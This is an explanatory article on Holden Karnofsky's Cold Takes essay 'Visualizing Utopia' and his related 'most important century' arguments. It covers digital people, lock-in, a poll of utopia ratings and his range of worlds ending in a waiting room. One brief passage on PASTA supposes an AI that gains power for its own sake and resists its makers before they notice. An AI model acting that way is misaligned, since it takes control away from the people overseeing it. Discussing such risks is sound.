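# Holden Karnofsky's "Visualizing Utopia" and the problem of describing a good long-run future

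## The post, its author and the "most important century" series

*Visualizing Utopia* is an essay that Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist and AI safety researcher, published on his blog Cold Takes on 14 December 2021. In it he tries to help readers picture a future far better than the present, although most attempts to describe one put people off. A week earlier, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he had defined utopia as a possible future much better than today that draws on greater wealth, knowledge and technology. The definition excludes communities that people might found now and policies that a government might adopt now.

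Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, in 2007. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes bigger risks and is now called Coefficient Giving, and he was still helping to run it when he wrote about utopia. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) and Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describe him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models grow more capable. Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* page, which is out of date, still lists him as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In February 2026 he set out his own views on the third version of Anthropic's policy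 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He had ties to the company's founders before he worked there. In the acknowledgements to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he thanks her for reading the earliest drafts and names her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of three people from whom much of his thinking comes.

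Karnofsky started the blog Cold Takes in July 2021. In its *First Post* (2021), he explained that the name refers to his practice of writing most posts at least a month before they appear and publishing only those that still seem worth reading. He announced themes ranging from the next 10,000 years to the ethics of donations and careers.

### Three posts in December 2021

The utopia posts came out on 7, 14 and 23 December, according to the archive of Cold Takes. In the first, Karnofsky complained that hardly anyone now debates where society should be heading in the long run. He partly blamed the way utopias are described, because detailed descriptions sound dull, homogeneous and alien, while abstract promises of freedom are hard to picture. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he responded with a range of worlds, from today's world without cancer to one of constant pleasure.

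In the third and shortest post, *Utopia links*, he shared fiction that readers had sent in and added his own suggestions. One story from readers was *Chaser 6*, by Alicorn. In it, people run as software and split into copies, each fixed in a mood that suits a task such as gardening or study, and the copies share their memories afterwards. Karnofsky expected some readers to see its world as a utopia and others as a dystopia. For the milder worlds in his range, he recommended the television shows *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, which have rivalry and heartache but plots that seldom depend on violence or material need. He admitted the comparison was "honestly a stretch".

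### The argument of the "most important century" series

By then Karnofsky had spent most of the blog's first half-year on a larger argument, the "most important century" series. He told an interviewer, in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that he wrote it partly because he and his colleagues were basing very big decisions on one belief about this century. On the series' contents page, Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series: roadmap*, he splits that belief into two claims and gives each "a good chance" of being true. The first is that people will develop technologies this century after which humans as we know them no longer drive world events. The second is that whatever takes their place will build very stable civilizations that spread across the galaxy and last for billions of years.

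In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argued that settling other planets looks feasible and that nobody else seems to have done it. He inferred that people alive now may stand at the start of a short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. Extending the timetable to 500 or even 100,000 years changes little, because the difference is less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's whole history. A sceptic could instead argue that settlement will never happen, because it is impossible, because nobody wants it, or because humanity destroys itself first. Karnofsky gave these possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%. He rejected only the near-certainty that the galaxy will stay empty, and he did not claim that filling it would be good.

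Digital people are the main reason Karnofsky's future would be unfamiliar as well as large. He set out the idea in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. One example would be a computer simulation of a particular person that lives in a virtual environment and responds to virtual weather or a virtual inbox just as the original would. The most likely way to create a digital person is mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it. Because digital people would be software, others could copy them or run them faster, and the designers of their environment could give it any rules they liked.

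A digital person need never suffer from cancer, whereas today someone with cancer suffers even if everyone on Earth would prefer that they didn't. A virtual environment could make assault impossible by having no way to transmit the signal of a punch. A digital person wondering whether to take up meditation could have a copy of themselves practise for several years and then look at the result. But the same control could serve a tyrant. If the law let the owner of a server run whatever they wished on it, they could copy people, force the copies to work and experiment on them. Digital people therefore make both better and worse futures possible, and Karnofsky thought that how the first years went could irreversibly settle which kind the world got.

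All of this matters much more if digital people would have experiences. Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* that they would. He imagined replacing one neuron in his brain with an electronic device that takes in and sends out the same signals, so that his behaviour stays the same, and then replacing the rest one at a time. If his experience were fading along the way, he would notice and might remark on it. But his behaviour never changes in this scenario, so he cannot have noticed anything. Finally, he imagined taking the artificial network out of his head and feeding it signals directly, which would make it a digital person.

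The argument is weakest where it moves from "he would not report a change" to "there was no change". The set-up fixes everything he says in advance, so he would report a vivid inner life whether or not he still had one, and a philosopher who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will not accept his reports as evidence. Karnofsky expected his conclusion to be common among philosophers of mind, though not universal. If he was wrong, he thought, digital people would still transform the economy and decide how biological humans lived, but the stakes would be lower. Being wrong would matter more for the utopia posts, since a perfect virtual world is worth little if nobody in it feels anything.

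In 2021 mind uploading seemed far off, and Karnofsky saw no good way to forecast when neuroscience would allow it. His argument uses AI as a shortcut. He laid the groundwork in *The Duplicator*, a post about an imaginary machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that makes instant copies of people. For most of history, he argued, economic growth reinforced itself because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when richer families began to have fewer children. Cheap copying would restore it. In his numerical example, 100 people make 100 units of goods a year, every 10 units pay for one more copy, and the year's ideas raise productivity by 5%. In the second year 110 people make 1.05 units each, and the total of 115.5 pays for 11.55 more copies. The population grows by 10%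 in the first year and 10.5% in the second, and the rate keeps rising until the numbers are too large for his spreadsheet.

A real economy would run into physical limits long before that. The example also assumes that the population of thinkers grows at least as fast as ideas become harder to find. Karnofsky acknowledged an open debate over whether economic history fits the accelerating pattern.

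In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky proposed that copies of AI systems, rather than of people, could close the same loop if they took over all the human work that moves science and technology forward. He called such a system PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It could be a collection of systems, some trained to write papers or criticise blueprints, others to judge originality or manage the rest. Once they could also find cheaper ways to make more of themselves, centuries' worth of discoveries might arrive quickly, possibly including mind uploading. The systems might also cause disaster. One that was rewarded in training whenever it gained control of more electric power might come to pursue it for its own sake, and its makers might not notice until it was strong enough to resist them.

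In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that AI powerful enough to bring about this kind of transition had a more than 10% chance of being developed by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He stressed that no established field of experts supported or opposed these forecasts.

### Lock-in

The last part of the argument is lock-in, the possibility that the main facts about a society, such as who rules it or which ideology prevails, stay fixed indefinitely. If the new civilization instead kept changing as unpredictably as human societies do, how it began would matter less. Karnofsky discussed the idea most fully in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. He asked why no emperor has ever achieved lock-in, and found reasons that technology could remove: rulers die, new generations bring new values, and governments cannot watch everyone. Digital people need not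 die, and a population that does not age and has filled its territory might have no new generations. Whoever controls a server can watch everyone on it, and can program the environment to reset to an earlier state whenever a forbidden change begins.

A government that could lock in its society might still choose not to. Karnofsky replied that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a free society faces the choice repeatedly, while a few years under rulers who want permanence could be enough to lock it in. This reasoning holds only if the risk in each new period does not shrink towards zero, and a society might shrink that risk by strengthening its safeguards over time.

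Another obstacle is war, since even a government with total control at home can fall to an outside attack. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed this objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky accepted that competition might outlast the other sources of change. But it might also end, if one power gained an overwhelming lead through AI or if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty. If it continued, it could still produce a predictable future, in which the most aggressive and hardest-working beings crowd out the rest and do little except strive for resources. The remaining possibility was a world that stayed free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way.

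Karnofsky found lock-in frightening by default, though he could imagine using it to protect human rights permanently. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and thought most of the series would still hold without it. He worried more about another gap, which was how complete automation has to be before AI changes the world quickly, or even very much at all.

### Where the utopia posts stand

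The utopia posts are not part of this series. Karnofsky's roadmap lists eleven main posts and six supplements, none of them about utopia. The same is true of the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, although it adds a seventh appendix on why anyone should talk about the world 10,000 years from now. His Cold Takes highlights page lists the utopia posts separately, as a "three-part series". They also came later than the series, whose last main post appeared in September 2021 and whose latest supplement in the archive is from 18 November.

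Karnofsky's writing on utopia shares premises with the series. In the first utopia post, he gives the possibility of a "most important century" as a reason to think about good outcomes as well as bad ones. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he refers readers who think any of the worlds is impossible to his posts on digital people, and says that the last world leans on them "especially hard".

The utopia posts address what a good long-run future would be like and whether anyone would want it, questions the series mostly leaves open. Karnofsky had argued in the series that the future could be very good or very bad, but he said little about the good version beyond the absence of disease, material poverty and violence, and a gain in wisdom and self-understanding. Apart from the wisdom, that is close to the most cautious world in *Visualizing Utopia*, which keeps everything about the present except its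 plain evils. He came closest to a fuller picture in the *Digital People FAQ*, where he imagined digital people who have full legal rights, marry, raise children whose minds blend their parents', and earn a living by designing virtual places for one another. He offered that story only to make the idea easier to grasp, and said he had made it optimistic so that it would not immediately turn into a dystopia.

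Karnofsky addressed that gap by describing five possible worlds, rather than a plan or a favourite world. He assumed as much wealth, technology and good policy as each world required, and claimed only that each had a decent chance of being feasible one day. He expected no single world to satisfy most readers, but hoped each reader would find some point along the range that did. Rather than rely on an abstract assertion of freedom, he introduced choice only at the end, in a fifth world whose citizens decide which of the other four to live in.

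## Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

Karnofsky gave a separate cause for each of the three faults he thought made detailed utopias unappealing. A world without conflict sounds dull because people find satisfaction and meaning in overcoming difficulties, or just in struggling with them. He thought friendship depends on conflict too. Jokes often make fun of someone, people grow close by getting through hard times together, and writing guides advise authors to give their characters troubles so that readers care about them. When he thinks about his own life, he thinks of his hopes, his worries and what he has come through, and most utopias seem to have less room for these.

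Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life has to choose particular work, meals and pastimes. Any one way of living appeals to only a small part of the population, and readers tend to imagine everyone in the new world living that way. In a 2023 interview with Salon, the futurist Monika Bielskyte made a harsher complaint, that marginalised people "literally don't exist in utopias". A writer could address her complaint with a more varied cast, but Karnofsky's problem would remain if all the characters lived by the same customs.

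Utopias seem alien because people value more about their present lives than they can list. They can't check whether an imagined world has kept all of it, so they feel that something is missing. Karnofsky also thinks most people prefer to improve things one step at a time and feel uneasy about a world many steps away. He suspects that someone from 1,000 years ago, or even 50, might take a description of today's world for a horrible dystopia, although he thinks today's world is probably much better than theirs.

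### *Walden Two* and *Brave New World*

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community run on the findings of behavioural science. In the Wikipedia summary he quoted, members work about four hours a day, may choose a new workplace every morning, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each sentence of the summary sounded to him like an improvement on life today, but the whole made him picture fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for.

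The details made the description more off-putting. The community raises its children together, treats free affection as normal and forbids personal thanks. Members enforce a code of conduct on themselves, and counsellors help them follow it. Karnofsky imagined living there with friends who were all afraid to challenge the pressure to conform, even though they didn't know where it came from.

Karnofsky read this fear into the summary, which does not mention it, and he thinks other readers do the same with most utopias. But Skinner's novel gives readers some grounds for the fear. As Big Think points out, the community is not democratic and rejects free will, and many reviewers have found its founder despotic despite his denials. Distrust of Walden Two may therefore be a fair judgement of its institutions, and a better description would not remove it. Other readers liked the book enough to found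 communities modelled on it, one of which, Los Horcones in Mexico, impressed Skinner. This fits Karnofsky's point that a particular way of life attracts a minority better than it fits the idea that detail repels nearly everyone.

Aldous Huxley meant the world of *Brave New World* (1932) to repel readers. It has wealth, peace and advanced technology, and its citizens keep saying how wonderful it is. Karnofsky found all three faults in it. The state engineers and raises every child, and monogamy and romantic choice have disappeared. When an official asks a group of boys whether they have ever had to wait for something they wanted, one recalls waiting nearly four weeks for a girl and calls the feeling horrible. His disgust at an ordinary emotion makes him seem alien. The dullness is clearest in an argument between Mustapha Mond, a ruler of this world, and an outsider called the Savage, who wants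 poetry, danger and sin. Mond answers that he is also asking for old age, hunger, cancer and typhoid, and the Savage says he claims them all.

Readers often admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia. Karnofsky suspected that this "writes itself", because any future world described in enough detail already worries people. But Huxley's state breeds people into castes, conditions them from infancy to accept their place and keeps them calm with a drug. The castes also show that a society can have variety without choice, since its citizens live in very different ways but hardly any of them chose how. Readers may be objecting to this coercion, which is a fault of Huxley's world, rather than to the way he describes it.

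### The survey

Karnofsky drew on more than his own reactions to novels. A few years earlier, he had looked for an academic field that studied utopias and found only utopian studies, which is rooted in literary criticism. At the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, several people told him they had come because it was close by, and speakers often seemed to use "utopian" as an insult. He contrasted this neglect with the large social-science literature on auctions.

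One reader disputed this picture by pointing to HISTOPIA, a project of about 30 researchers led by the historian Juan Pro Ruiz. They study utopian plans and experimental communities from the nineteenth century to the present, and Pro Ruiz sees utopian thinking as a useful guide to a better future. But the project acknowledges that literary approaches predominate in the field, and its researchers mostly study utopias that people have already imagined or attempted, whereas Karnofsky wanted a debate about new ones. Literary scholars have taken up his other question, which is why utopias are so hard to describe. Davidson, for example, begins a book reviewed in Strange Horizons by asking why writers find better worlds so difficult to put into words.

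Karnofsky could find no data on which utopias people like, so he ran a poll. He picked the most appealing visions he could find and added several of his own. Most of his search was in *The Utopia Reader*, an anthology edited by Gregory Claeys and Lyman Tower Sargent that consists almost entirely of fiction. He used Positly, a service that recruits study participants, to poll several hundred people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They rated the utopias on a 5-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4.

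Single features of a utopia scored much higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reported average scores of 4.5 or higher for "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender.

All three of these features remove an evil without specifying how people would spend their days. A full description also gives people more to dislike. Someone who approves of nine features out of ten may rate the whole world lower because of the tenth, even if nothing about that world seems dull, homogeneous or alien. Karnofsky reported no ratings for those three faults. His results support the claim that whole utopias are hard to make appealing, but they do not establish why.

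Averages also hide how much respondents disagree, which matters to Karnofsky's diagnosis. A world averages 3.5 if half the respondents give it 5 and half give it 2, but also if half give it 3 and half give it 4. The first world would delight half the population, as we would expect from his account of homogeneity, while the second would leave everyone lukewarm. An average of 3.5 is also above the middle of the scale, which is some way from revulsion.

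The highest-scoring utopia was about freedom. People can do anything that does not interfere with someone else's life. They can buy or sell whatever they like, and they choose how to spend their days and educate their children. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written that centered on government did "horribly".

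However, the winning text describes more than freedom. Technology and wealth let everyone afford whatever they want, and in the last sentence, they all feel happy and fulfilled and have strong friendships. A world where everyone is guaranteed to be happy should appeal to readers whatever its rules are.

Rory Gillis relied on this result in a defence of "AI ideal governance", which is research into which institutions and norms should eventually govern AI. Critics object that any such ideal will impose one way of life on people who want different things. Gillis answered that a utopia can be built around freedom, and that Karnofsky's respondents preferred such a utopia to less liberal ones.

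A commenter replied that freedom might appeal to people only when nothing is scarce. A version of the freedom utopia that left out happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests that freedom has some appeal of its own. But the other utopias in the top five all emphasised abundance, and people who can do whatever they want are presumably not short of money. The commenter also doubted that abundance would stop people fighting over resources, since billionaires are already close to it and most seem keen to keep what they have. Gillis agreed that abundance was plausibly part of the appeal and said that how it relates to freedom was an open question. The objection is a bigger problem for Gillis, who wanted ideals that could guide action now, than for Karnofsky, whose definition of utopia already assumes much greater wealth.

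### Abstract or concrete

Karnofsky compared the winning text to the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick lists dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball manager Casey Stengel. He thought no single kind of life could be best for all of them, so his utopia is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, and those who are unhappy with theirs can leave and start another. The state protects individual rights and makes sure contracts are voluntary.

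Nozick does not describe one way of life for everyone, so his readers can assume they would keep most of what they enjoy now. But this leaves them with little to picture, and Karnofsky thought a world people can't picture is not compelling. He called this "a kind of paradox", because adding enough detail to make the world vivid brings back the risk of all three faults.

His survey only partly supports this. The freedom utopia is the kind of abstract description he considered uncompelling, yet it was rated highest. Vagueness may lower readers' approval of a utopia less than detail does, but it could still reduce their motivation more. The survey's 5-point ratings don't measure motivation, which Karnofsky cared about because he wanted people to feel how much is at stake in the long-run future.

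Not everyone dislikes concrete utopias. Omelas, the city in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, depends for its happiness on the torment of one child. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) wrote in *Actually possible* that, without the child, the city sounded fairly good to him at a glance. One of Karnofsky's readers thought that homogeneity was the main obstacle to an appealing utopia and that a world of communities designed by their own members would remove it. Such a world could keep some conflict, because people would still compete for status and attention, as they do in sport.

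### Other explanations

Karnofsky considered, but set aside, the political explanation that people may distrust utopia because they fear its believers will use any means to achieve it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that reason cannot settle disputes about ultimate ends, so people with rival blueprints for society will end up using force. He recommended fighting definite evils instead. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, held that genuine goods such as liberty and equality conflict, so no society can have all of them in full, and that people who believe otherwise can excuse almost any sacrifice.

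Karnofsky admitted that he did not know these arguments well. He replied that strong views about today's laws are just as dangerous but attract less scorn, and that even communism now gets a warmer reception than utopia. He overlooks that a perfect and permanent society would be a much greater gain than a change in the law, and so can seem to justify much more. Popper's advice also fits the survey, in which people agreed most about hunger, violence and discrimination. If Berlin's argument is right, it poses a deeper problem for Karnofsky, because some ways of life would exclude each other in reality and not only in descriptions of utopia.

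Fear of communism cannot fully explain the dislike of utopias, since contempt for them is much older than the Soviet Union. *Utopia in the Age of Survival* describes the word "utopia" as a handy term of criticism among educated elites throughout modernity. In 1849 the French socialist Auguste Blanqui, accused of inciting violence, complained that his enemies used it to mean "murderer". Even so, one of Karnofsky's readers thought that utopian ideas were more respectable in the 1940s than they are now, and suspected that twentieth-century history was the reason. If so, Karnofsky's diagnosis must be supplemented with a political explanation. Utopias were no easier to describe in the 1940s, so the difficulty of describing them cannot explain why their reputation has fallen since.

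Robin Hanson explained the problem by what people privately want. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky quoted his claim that allegiance to a peaceful and prosperous ideal world is "paper thin". According to Hanson, people think about distant matters in terms of ideals that make them look good, but about nearby matters in terms of what they really want, which includes fights that would raise them above others. A utopia offers few excuses for such fights. Karnofsky thought people would miss the meaning and companionship that struggle brings, while Hanson thought they would miss the chance to win. If Hanson is right, people who expect to lose most contests should like utopias better than people who expect to win them, but the survey results that Karnofsky reported do not test this.

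Other readers suspected that people are protecting themselves from disappointment. One had asked friends why they didn't want to live forever, and some said they had spent years making peace with death and did not want false hope. In 2026, icely brought up a popular reading of the Omelas story in *icely's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. According to this reading, people can believe in a utopia only if it has a secret downside. A commenter there thought this suspicion was reasonable, because many people who promised imminent abundance had bad intentions. These explanations concern disbelief more than distaste. They also fit Karnofsky's reaction to *Walden Two* fairly well, since he read a pleasant summary and imagined something ominous behind it.

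Utopias may also suffer from literary fashion. *The Utopian Imagination*, a post on a philosophy blog, notes that plenty of dystopias are simplistic too, and asks whether they get more credit because pessimism seems serious. George Orwell gave a different explanation in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", a 1940s essay that Karnofsky cites as the closest precedent for his point about dullness. Orwell argued that writers can describe happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner because they are usually poor. Orwell compared people who invent utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. The best-rated features in Karnofsky's survey all describe the absence of something bad. People badly want to be rid of hunger, but its absence would not give them much to enjoy once they were used to it.

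One reader blamed the nature of literature, arguing that stories need tension and change, so perfectly satisfied people make poor characters, however good their lives are. Karnofsky had already denied that utopias fail only as entertainment, and the summary of *Walden Two* put him off even though it was hardly a story. But he acknowledged that the most successful fictional utopias, *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, mostly show advanced civilisations dealing with hostile ones.

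Kenny Easwaran, a reader whose comment Karnofsky shared, saw the 2013 film *Her* as a utopia with about as much suffering as a romantic comedy. The main character is getting over a breakup and falling in love with his phone's operating system, in a Los Angeles where the world's larger problems seem to be gone. The film has no enemy, but the heartbreak keeps it from being dull. It also follows one man without suggesting that everyone lives as he does, which makes its utopia less homogeneous. But it does both by leaving most of ordinary life as it is today.

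## From today's world without cancer to a choice of worlds

Karnofsky began his range even closer to ordinary life than *Her* does. His first world is exactly like today's except that cancer does not exist. People still die, suffer and struggle. He chose cancer because he thought everyone could accept its removal without hesitation, whereas an end to inequality or sadness would make at least some people uncomfortable. Readers can then remove whatever else they consider plainly bad. His examples are other diseases, hunger, racism, sexism and violence, except violence that people agree to, as in martial arts.

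This most conservative utopia avoids all three faults, because readers already know what life in it is like. It is also the least exciting, and Karnofsky conceded that it isn't really a utopia in the traditional sense. Removing only cancer might leave the rest of life much as it was, but the world becomes less familiar as the list of removed problems grows. Without disease, people would live much longer, which would upset pensions, careers and inheritance. Without violence, they would not need armies.

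At the radical end, everyone is as happy as possible all the time, and nothing from present life has to remain. In Karnofsky's versions, people might lie in a stupor of simple pleasure, live in a state of acceptance and enlightenment, or repeat one pleasant moment forever with no memory to make it boring. He included this world only to mark the end of the range, and called it "off-the-charts dull, homogeneous, and alien".

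This world would seem dull only to outsiders, since its residents would be enjoying every moment. A reader who believes that a life is exactly as good as it feels should ignore the dullness and might rank this world first. But anyone who also values friendship or achievement has a reason to reject it, whatever the residents remember. Karnofsky noted that many people see this world as a dystopia, but he did not argue for either view.

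### Art, games and science

The third world is moderately conservative, and technology has made its art far more ambitious. In one work, the viewer enters a realistic recreation of part of the twentieth century and lives through roughly the first 50 years of a fictional person's life. At about 25 they fall in love and marry. The marriage has many ups and downs but is a highlight of their life, until it slowly and painfully falls apart when they are around 50. Soon after the divorce, they wander into a bar and hear a band playing a song that perfectly suits the moment, and the simulation ends there. People call the whole work a "song" and judge it as one. A similar work that builds up to a perfectly timed meal is a "sandwich". People also fight realistic virtual wars, in which anyone killed simply leaves the game.

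The song lets people choose heartbreak in a world that no longer forces hunger or illness on them. But Karnofsky did not address who would play the spouse. If the spouse is a conscious digital person, they go through a 25-year marriage and a divorce for someone else's entertainment, and perhaps stop existing when the song ends. If the spouse is not conscious, the viewer has spent the marriage alone. A second viewer could volunteer for the part, but they would have to want to experience a work that ends in divorce.

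Everyone in this world has food, medical care and good health whether or not they work, and violence does no permanent damage. Nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything, except that people can keep others out of their own spaces and games. People can trade more or less freely as long as nobody falls below a minimum level of resources, and those who make popular work get richer than others. Karnofsky removed the need to earn a living but kept property, inequality, romance, family life and religion. Some people make art or do science, while others promote that work, manage the money or do repairs. They argue about taste, mock each other, and often fail to get the careers they wanted.

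These frictions keep the world from being dull, and the range of jobs and tastes keeps it from being homogeneous. It is more alien than the first world because much of today's economy is gone, but Karnofsky hoped readers could picture a job there similar enough to any job they would want to keep.

Karnofsky expected some readers to object that they wanted more meaningful work, such as saving lives. He replied that most people don't save lives now, and that those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled. This misses part of the objection, because a surgeon may care less about feeling fulfilled than about whether the patient lives. Ordinary work also has a purpose that this world would weaken. In *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* (2021), a forum thread for readers' responses, Karnofsky wrote that most people have a clear sense that they need to work or provide care to support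 their families. He suggested checking whether people who can afford to stop working become less happy when they do, and guessed that they don't. If he guessed wrong, guaranteed subsistence would take away a source of happiness that art and games might not replace.

The fourth world differs from the third mainly in its residents' state of mind. Through meditation and similar practices, nearly everyone has become much calmer. They still compete and create, but failure hurts them less, and they are less inclined to envy others or look down on them. Karnofsky found this world slightly more dull, homogeneous and alien than the third. Because outward circumstances are about the same in both, a reader who prefers the third may think that some emotional pain is worth keeping, or may want the calm for themselves but dislike the homogeneity of a whole society of calm people.

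### Television and film

Karnofsky recommended several shows as a taste of the third world, including *Glee*, a musical comedy about a school choir. He was less sure about *Friday Night Lights*, a drama about high-school American football, because too much of its plot might involve money troubles off the field. He advised trying more than one show, since nobody wants to live among characters they dislike. For the calmer fourth world, he suggested the police comedy *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, whose characters are nice and happy. Its detectives technically fight crime, but he thought they could just as easily be a sports team or people playing an elaborate detective game.

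Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for thinking and learning, wrote on Twitter the same day that he loved the idea of getting a feel for a moderate utopia through shows about sport or the performing arts. But much of the drama in such shows can still come from scarcity. A singing contest is more gripping when the singer needs the prize to escape a dead-end job, and nobody in the third of these worlds would need it for that. *The Great British Baking Show* is a better example than most, because its winner receives a cake stand and no money, yet contestants still cry when their sponges collapse.

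In Karnofsky's comment thread, Kenny Easwaran based his case for *Her* on its setting as well as its mild plot. The main character lives in a Los Angeles full of skyscrapers, where people seem to easily afford spacious, sunny apartments. He can take the subway to the beach and a fast train to Lake Tahoe, and he has a fulfilling job writing letters for clients to send to people they love. He worries that others will judge him for dating an operating system, but only his ex reacts badly. Apart from that relationship, Easwaran had heard the most complaints about the men's high-waisted trousers.

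The film shows that a detailed future doesn't have to put people off, although they might like the same apartments and trains less if a writer presented them as a plan for society.

### Finding a balance

Karnofsky expected most readers to find each of these four worlds either too similar to the present to be good enough, or so different that it might lose things they value. He wanted them to see that improvement trades off against familiarity, and to look for the balance they preferred between the extremes.

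However, a trade-off does not guarantee that an acceptable balance exists. Suppose a reader scores worlds out of ten for familiarity and for improvement, and wants at least seven on both. The most conservative world scores ten for familiarity and two for improvement, and the most radical scores two and ten. If each added point of improvement removes a point of familiarity, the middle world scores six on both, and no world satisfies this reader, even if they accept everything Karnofsky said about the trade-off. Other readers could find a satisfactory world if they had lower standards, or if some large improvements took away little that they cared about.

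Karnofsky himself found none of the four satisfying. He found the fifth world, his "meta" option, "somewhat plausible and satisfying". Its appeal is that it lets people try several worlds and change their minds, instead of settling on another point between the extremes.

### The waiting room

Each citizen of the fifth world starts in a waiting room with four doors, one for each of the worlds already described. They choose a door and a way of reviewing the choice. For example, they might remember the waiting room throughout and return whenever they silently recite a pass code. Or they might forget that they can return, but find themselves back in the room after ten years, free to resume their old life or pick another door. Anyone can add a world of their own design to the list, even one with its own waiting room. Karnofsky made lives long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind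 each door, or 480 to 560 years in total.

A hypothetical resident called Ruth wants to be a famous critic in the world of art and games. She chooses to forget the exit so that success will seem to matter, and to review her choice every ten years. By the first review she has failed as a critic, but she has married and had a daughter, so she chooses to go back to that world. If she spends two tries of 65 years behind this door, 130 years in all, she returns to the waiting room twelve times before the end. With two such tries behind every door, she would live for 520 years and return 51 times.

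A pass code would protect Ruth better than the ten-year review. If her marriage became miserable in the second year, she could leave that day instead of enduring eight more years without knowing that an exit existed. But the pass code would also change what she came for, because failure is less serious to someone who can leave at any moment. She might abandon a hard period that she would later have been glad she got through. A pass code would hardly work behind the door to constant pleasure, because someone in bliss has no motive to recite it. A fixed review would at least bring her out, though her decision might then depend on whether the bliss had worn off, which Karnofsky did not specify.

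In the comment thread, one reader quoted the philosopher Mike Huemer's argument that reincarnation would be a better afterlife than heaven. Each life would contain real struggles, and living would never become boring because people would forget everything between lives. Ruth's forgetting serves the same purpose, but if she recovers her memories at each review, she will eventually be judging her choices with centuries of experience and might be tired of all four worlds.

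### Exits, children and enforcement

Forgetting works only if nobody reminds the people who chose to forget. Karnofsky added in a footnote that residents who remember the waiting room cannot tell the others about it, or at least cannot reliably convince them. If Ruth's sister remembered the room and saw that Ruth was miserable, she could not help by telling her the truth. Ruth agreed to this beforehand, but the people running the system would have to block her sister's words or make them sound mad.

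In another footnote, Karnofsky linked to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), which a reader had named as their favourite utopia six days earlier. Alexander imagined a wizard who gives a ship to any group large enough to settle an uninhabited island. Conservative Christians could found one community, strict libertarians another, and dieters a third that bans open boxes of donuts in the workplace. Alexander acknowledged that Nozick had proposed something similar.

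Freedom on the islands depends on a central government, UniGov. It runs an army that all the communities pay for, to stop them from invading each other. It also stops damage that spreads, such as carbon emissions, and lets each community decide how much outside media to admit. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to stop its members from leaving.

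Alexander did not think embassies would be enough for children, who may not know they can leave or may feel that leaving would betray their family. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and makes every child take a class about the other communities and how to reach them. Karnofsky's rule about forgetting does nearly the opposite by letting people live without knowing there is an exit. He did not say what happens to children born behind a door, although people in the third world he describes raise families. These children never chose their world, and a class about the waiting room would remind the parents who chose to forget it. The system could instead bring children to the room when they reach adulthood, but if a child picked another door, the parents would lose a son or daughter without understanding why.

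Alexander also doubted that many people would use a right to leave. Americans can move between fifty states with quite different policies, but they seldom move for political reasons, because property, jobs, friends and family keep them in place. The review takes Ruth to the exit, so she doesn't have to seek it out. But her daughter is still behind the door, so her twelve returns may give her far fewer than twelve real chances to leave.

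The hardest question is who enforces the rules. Like the server owners in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, the operators of the waiting room could have almost unlimited power over the people inside, and they would also control residents' memories. If they secretly cancelled the ten-year reviews, residents who had forgotten the room would not know they had lost anything. Programmers could build safeguards into the software, but someone would still have to decide who may change it. Alexander's islanders at least know UniGov exists and could object if it closed the embassies.

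Worlds that residents add would need limits too. A resident could add one without an exit, or one whose waiting room led only to worse places, so the original pass codes and reviews would have to work everywhere. Alexander would allow a community to live under an absolute monarch if its members could leave. That condition does little to protect someone who has forgotten the exit, so the harshest worlds might have to admit only people who remember it.

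A cruel world also needs victims. Another reader in the thread admired the epilogues of *Worth the Candle*, a long online novel, in which people choose their own heaven and everything requires consent. For urges that no one would consent to, people can use beings with no inner experience. Karnofsky passed on the recommendation without having read the novel, because the epilogues sounded similar to his own approach. He could not easily adopt their solution, since he had argued that a simulation that works like a human brain would have experiences. The victims would have to be much simpler than people but still behave convincingly enough to satisfy whoever wanted to hurt them.

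### Peak moments and lists of improvements

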